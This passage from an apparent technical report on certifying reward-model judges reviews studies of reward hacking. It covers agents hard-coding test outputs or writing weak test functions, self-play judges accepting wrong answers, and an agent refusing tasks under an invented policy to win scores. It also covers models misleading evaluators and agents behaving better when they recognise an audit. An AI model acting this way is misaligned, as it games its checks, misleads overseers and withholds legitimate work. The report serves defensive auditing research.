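| The labels are fresh | All that use audits | Developers use them to choose a checkpoint, repair the judge or train the agent | Draw a new sample |
| Audited answers are typical and their labels intact | All that use audits | The agent recognises an audit or reaches the labels | Choose answers after the agent has written them, and keep the labels out of its reach |

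### Corrections that move the error

When developers find that a judge favours an irrelevant feature, such as length, they often correct the judge and test the correction on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the correction can pass this test and still push the agent toward a different error.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model and added a penalty for long answers. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens on average, as intended. But the trained model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who tested only those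 would have missed the drop in accuracy on open questions.

A simplified model explains how this happens. Suppose the judge's score is $a$ times an answer's length, plus $b$ times its confidence, plus $w$ times its quality, and only the last term is true reward. Suppose also that the three features are normally distributed in the reference policy's answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that training uses a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Removing the length term from the score then changes the trained agent's average confidence and average true reward by

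$$-\frac{\rho_{LC}\,a}{\beta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\frac{\rho_{LQ}\,a\,w}{\beta}.$$

Here $\rho_{LC}$ is the correlation between length and confidence in the reference policy's answers, and $\rho_{LQ}$ is the correlation between length and quality. Suppose $a = 0.5$ and $w = \beta = 1$. If $\rho_{LC} = -0.4$, so that shorter answers tend to be more confident, the correction raises confidence by 0.2. The correction lowers true reward by 0.2 if $\rho_{LQ} = 0.4$ (longer answers tend to be better) and raises it by 0.2 if $\rho_{LQ} = -0.4$ (longer answers tend to be worse).

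The fixed test answers may not have the same correlations as the reference policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.9) that, depending on the reference policy, the same correction can help, replace one bias with another, or lower the true reward, even though every score computed on the test answers is the same in all three cases. This holds even if the developers know the true reward of every test answer.

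They also retested a published length correction on five reward models, using best-of-$n$ selection. Across all the answers to a set of chatbot prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-$n$ compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of the four this negative correlation was stronger than the original positive one. After the correction, the selected answers did worse in comparisons with another model in two cases and better in two.

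Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on the outputs an agent produces when it optimizes against the corrected judge, using best-of-$n$ or a short training run and at least two reference policies. They also recommend measuring true reward and tracking features that the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved elsewhere.

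After the judge is corrected, the audit behind a certificate has to be redone. Suppose three quarters of the false passes at checkpoint A in the invented run are long, padded answers, and the developers change the judge to reject them. The gap at A falls from 12 points to 3. A new audit could confirm this, but the next round of training will reward whatever bad answers the new judge still passes, so the 3-point figure does not limit the gap at the next checkpoint.

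### Errors that become more convincing

A judge's errors can also grow when nobody interferes with the judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied self-play in which Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems, judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning when it wrote answers, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that it could mistakenly accept.

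After two rounds, the judge passed 94% of answers to 1,319 test questions, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. To find out why, Zhou had the fixed original judge score wrong answers to a subset of 128 questions from before and after training. The share it accepted rose from 65% to 89%, although the number of wrong answers hardly changed. A control run that rewarded correctness instead of the judge's approval showed no such rise.

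Before training, the judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones on the full test set. Reusing those rates to estimate accuracy from the judge's final pass rate gives 92%, more than four times the true value.

Other judges that had played no part in the training were fooled too:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the agent's own judge | 65% | 91% |
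| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

Requiring three judges to agree helps less than it seems to, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Training against this combined judge raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which Zhou had kept out of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

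Zhou's remedy is to make the judge give its own answer before it uses the agent's. The judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution and reject if uncertain. It accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first, with the agent's answer still in view. Zhou also used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved the question without seeing the agent's answer and accepted only an exact match. This version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three training runs.

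The stricter version also limits false passes. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it can accept a wrong answer only when its own answer is wrong. Zhou uses this to limit the fraction of wrong answers that the judge accepts. It also follows that the share of the agent's answers that are false passes cannot exceed the share of questions the judge gets wrong, whatever policy the agent has learned in training.

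Suppose the developers label the judge's own answers to 400 randomly drawn questions and find 28 mistakes. They can then be 95% confident that the exploitation gap on such questions is at most 9.5 points for every policy. This bound holds only if the judge stays frozen and solves each question only once. If it solved the question afresh for each of 16 candidate answers, the agent would have 16 chances to match a mistake.

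This remedy requires a judge that can do the task, and it requires answers that a program can match exactly. On programming problems with best-of-16 selection, committing first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. It raised the gap from 59 to 64 points for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Essays and medical advice have no single answer to match, and Zhou leaves them to future work.

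### Exploits that the reference policy never shows

Reweighting an old audit by likelihood ratios gives the correct frequency on average, but an audit of practical size can still miss, almost every time, an exploit that training has made common. Suppose the reference policy uses some exploit once in 100,000 answers, and training raises this to 20%. The likelihood ratio is then 20,000. An audit of 400 reference answers contains the exploit about once in 250 attempts, and in that case the reweighted estimate of its frequency is 5,000%. In the other 249 attempts the estimate is zero, which brings the average to the correct 20%.

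Training is far more likely to find the exploit than the audit is, because it samples many more answers. With 256 answers per step for 400 steps, a policy would produce the exploit at least once in 64% of runs even if its probabilities never changed. With four times as many answers per step, that rises to 98%. Once the exploit has appeared and earned a high score, training makes it more common.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this process in 325 training runs on programming problems, where the agent could earn full reward through a known loophole. It defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. An agent that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner. Sampling more answers per problem and starting with the easy problems each made onset earlier. In one of the two environments, writing the expected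 outputs of the example tests directly into the program eventually became the dominant behaviour, although other kinds of failure had been much more common at the start.

Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, learns from a few small training runs how a rewarded hack on one problem changes behaviour on others. Once fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset of hacking for eight training set-ups of a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five actual runs of each set-up. The team also used it to order training problems, which delayed onset by an average of 97% compared with four standard orders.

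Such forecasts could help developers decide when to audit most often, but they don't limit exploitation. SimHack sorts every answer as correct, hacked or other, using hidden tests and checks designed for the known loophole. An exploit that those checks don't detect would not appear in the forecast. Outcomes also vary by chance between runs. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B, the judge's pass rate became inflated in three of the five runs, so a clean audit of one run doesn't show that another run of the same recipe is clean.

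Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a single known bias in a judge and recorded when the agent learned to exploit it. The bias was a bonus for certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a particular format. In eight runs on two datasets, six agents learned to exploit the bias, at steps from 68 to 478. Wang and colleagues think the other two did not because the rewarded features were rare in their answers, and suggest that longer training might have been enough. A clean audit at step 400 would therefore have been accurate for several of these policies but would have poorly predicted their later behavior.

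The tricks that agents found early tended to be ones that already appeared about as often in good answers as in bad ones. On both datasets, agents took more than 450 steps to find self-praise, which was more common in bad answers. In five of the six runs, the exploit's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset, so audits spaced 100 steps apart could miss most of the rise.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the step where an exploit begins by comparing early answers with late ones. The agent had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and scores, but wasn't told which bias the researchers had planted. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, while simpler monitors that checked each step separately missed three of the six cases. This makes the agent a promising way to detect exploits that leave a visible pattern in the text. Developers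 would still need an audit to learn how many answers the exploit affects.

A cap on the likelihood ratio is a stronger protection because it keeps rare exploits rare, whether or not anyone knows they exist. But it also severely limits how much the agent can use good answers that were equally rare.

Developers can also look for weaknesses before training by writing exploits themselves. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) does this for a task in which a model explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. A computer can compute exactly which features of the request determined the decision, so the true reward is known. The researchers wrote faithful, incomplete and padded explanations and measured how often each of several flawed judges preferred the worse explanation in each pair.

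One judge checked only whether the features named in an explanation were enough to determine the decision. An explanation can pass that check by naming almost every feature, and in a test the judge preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time. As that result suggested, an agent trained against this judge learned to pad its explanations with extra features. The judge's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Agents trained on the true reward reached 0.87 on average.

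The test predicted the kind of failure much better than its size. In the original runs, training against this judge gave 0.22 less true reward than training on the exact reward. In ten runs with a second implementation, the gap was between 0.02 and 0.10, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why it was smaller. A test with handwritten exploits can therefore give a reason to fix a judge before training, but it can't supply the number in a certificate, and it covers only the exploits that someone thought of.

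### Auditors who miss false passes

Auditing the current policy solves the problems of old labels and missing exploits, but it relies on the auditors. Let $m$ be the miss rate, the fraction of false passes that auditors mark as correct. If the true gap is $g$, auditors find false passes at a rate of only $g(1-m)$. An upper limit $U$ computed from their labels is really a limit on that smaller rate, so the corrected limit is

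$$g\le\frac{U}{1-m}.$$

At checkpoint A, the audit gave a limit of 15 points. If auditors miss half of the false passes, the correct limit is 30 points, and the guaranteed share of correct answers falls from 75% to 60%, too low to show that A beats the reference policy. Marking correct answers as wrong makes the upper limit more cautious, but it can invalidate a limit on the gap's growth, because that calculation subtracts a lower limit for the reference policy.

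The miss rate is uncertain. Suppose experts review random answers from A until they have found 60 false passes, and the ordinary auditors missed 30 of them. At 97.5% confidence, the miss rate could be as high as 63%. The audit's limit at the same confidence is 15.6 points, so the combined 95% limit is 42 points.

A better method adds the missed false passes instead of dividing by the share that auditors catch. Experts recheck a random sample of the audited answers and count the false passes that the auditors missed. If they recheck 100 and find no misses, missed false passes make up at most 3.6% of answers, again at 97.5% confidence. The gap is then at most $15.6+3.6=19.2$ points. If they find 12, which is typical when auditors miss half, the limit is 35.6 points. This limit is tighter than 42 points and needs fewer expert reviews, since finding 60 false passes would require about 250. Both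 methods assume that the experts are right.

The recheck has to use answers from the current policy, because the miss rate can rise during training. Suppose that auditors can recognise half of A's false passes and that the developers use audit labels to correct the agent. The correction may remove every false pass that auditors recognise and none of the others. The gap then falls from 12 points to 6, but the auditors miss all the remaining false passes. They find none in another 400 audits, which gives a limit of 0.75 points. Dividing by the old catch rate of one half raises this only to 1.5 points, a quarter of the true gap.

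Training against the judge alone could also raise the miss rate if the features that persuade the judge persuade people too. Zhou cites Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences, taught models to mislead human evaluators. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback increased the share of a model's answers that received the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On one benchmark, unverified claims rose by 55.6%, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, rose by 57.8%. Those figures show that ratings can rise while honesty falls, but they do not measure the miss rate for auditors who have time to check each claim.

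### Stronger models as auditors

Because human labels are expensive, many experiments use a stronger language model as the independent check. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where this fails badly. They trained small judges to imitate the larger model gpt-oss-120b, then trained agents with the small judges' scores as the reward. The larger model also scored the agents' answers as a check, but its scores were not used in the reward.

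The check worked when the small judges gave a score directly. The agents' scores from the small judges kept rising, while their scores from the larger model eventually fell. When the small judges had learned to reason before scoring, both sets of scores rose to high levels, as if the agents had really improved.

The researchers then read about 100 answers from one of the highest-scoring agents, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same trick throughout. The agent refused the request, invented a policy that prohibited it, and added a note saying the refusal was correct. When asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform rules did not allow it to write text. The researchers rewrote the larger model's instructions several times to warn it about this pattern, but the model still gave such answers high scores. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a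 public creative-writing benchmark, where the agent beat a baseline model about 90% of the time.

An audit that used the larger model's verdicts as labels would have reported almost no exploitation, and adding more labels would only have made that wrong estimate more precise. A person reading a few of the answers would have seen the problem. Before developers replace human auditors with a model, they therefore need people to recheck a random sample of the model's labels on the current policy, just as experts recheck ordinary auditors.

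High agreement on a fixed set of answers does not guarantee that a judge will work well in training. One small judge that scored directly, using a rubric, had an agreement score of 89.7 out of 100 with gpt-oss-120b, while a smaller judge that reasoned first scored 85.9. Yet gpt-oss-120b came to rate the agents trained against the first judge poorly and those trained against the second well.

### Labels that have already been used

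If developers use audit labels to repair the judge, a bound computed from those labels is no longer valid, just as when they use the labels to choose a checkpoint. Suppose they train the judge on the 400 labels from A until it rejects all 48 false passes and still accepts every correct answer. Recomputing the bound with the same labels then gives no false passes in 400 and a limit of 0.75 points on the gap. But the judge may have learned little more than those 48 examples. If it rejects only a third of the other false passes at A, the true gap there is 8 points.

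The guarantee is restored if the developers draw a fresh random sample after they freeze the new judge. If the agent has trained on corrections to its answers to the old prompts, the sample should also use new prompts.

If that sample shows that the repaired judge is still too lenient and the developers use the sample to repair the judge again, they need another fresh sample. They also have to divide the permitted error among the attempts in advance, as with repeated attempts at training.

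### Audits that the agent can recognise

Random sampling makes an audit representative only if the agent behaves the same way whether or not auditors will check the answer. An agent that can tell may behave better when it expects a check. Suppose 12% of the agent's ordinary answers are false passes, but only 2% are when it recognises an audit. An audit of 400 recognisable prompts would typically find eight false passes and give a limit of 3.6 points, when the true gap is 12. Special wording, a separate server or a fixed schedule could reveal an audit. Training would reward the agent for noticing such signs if audit labels affected its reward.

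Developers can prevent this by choosing answers for audit after the agent has produced them. They record every answer during normal operation and then draw a random sample from the record. No answer has been selected when the agent writes it, so the sample represents the agent's behaviour even if the agent suspects that it is audited. The record must be complete, and the agent must not be able to predict the draw. For an agent that uses tools, the record should include its actions and their effects as well as its final message.

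This method certifies behaviour only in the setting where the developers recorded it. An agent that can tell training from deployment could behave differently in deployment, so a limit meant to hold there requires a sample of answers given to users.

The labels also need protection. In one of Deng and colleagues' environments, the prompt told the agent that a function called `run_tests()` would check its program, and the agent could earn full reward by writing a weak version of that function itself. Zhou kept the correct answers out of every prompt and never used them in training, so neither the agent nor the judge could adapt to them. The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that agents had sought out grading material during evaluations. Developers should therefore store the labels, the list of audited answers and the record where the agent cannot read or change them, because no correction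 to the bound can make up for labels the agent has altered.
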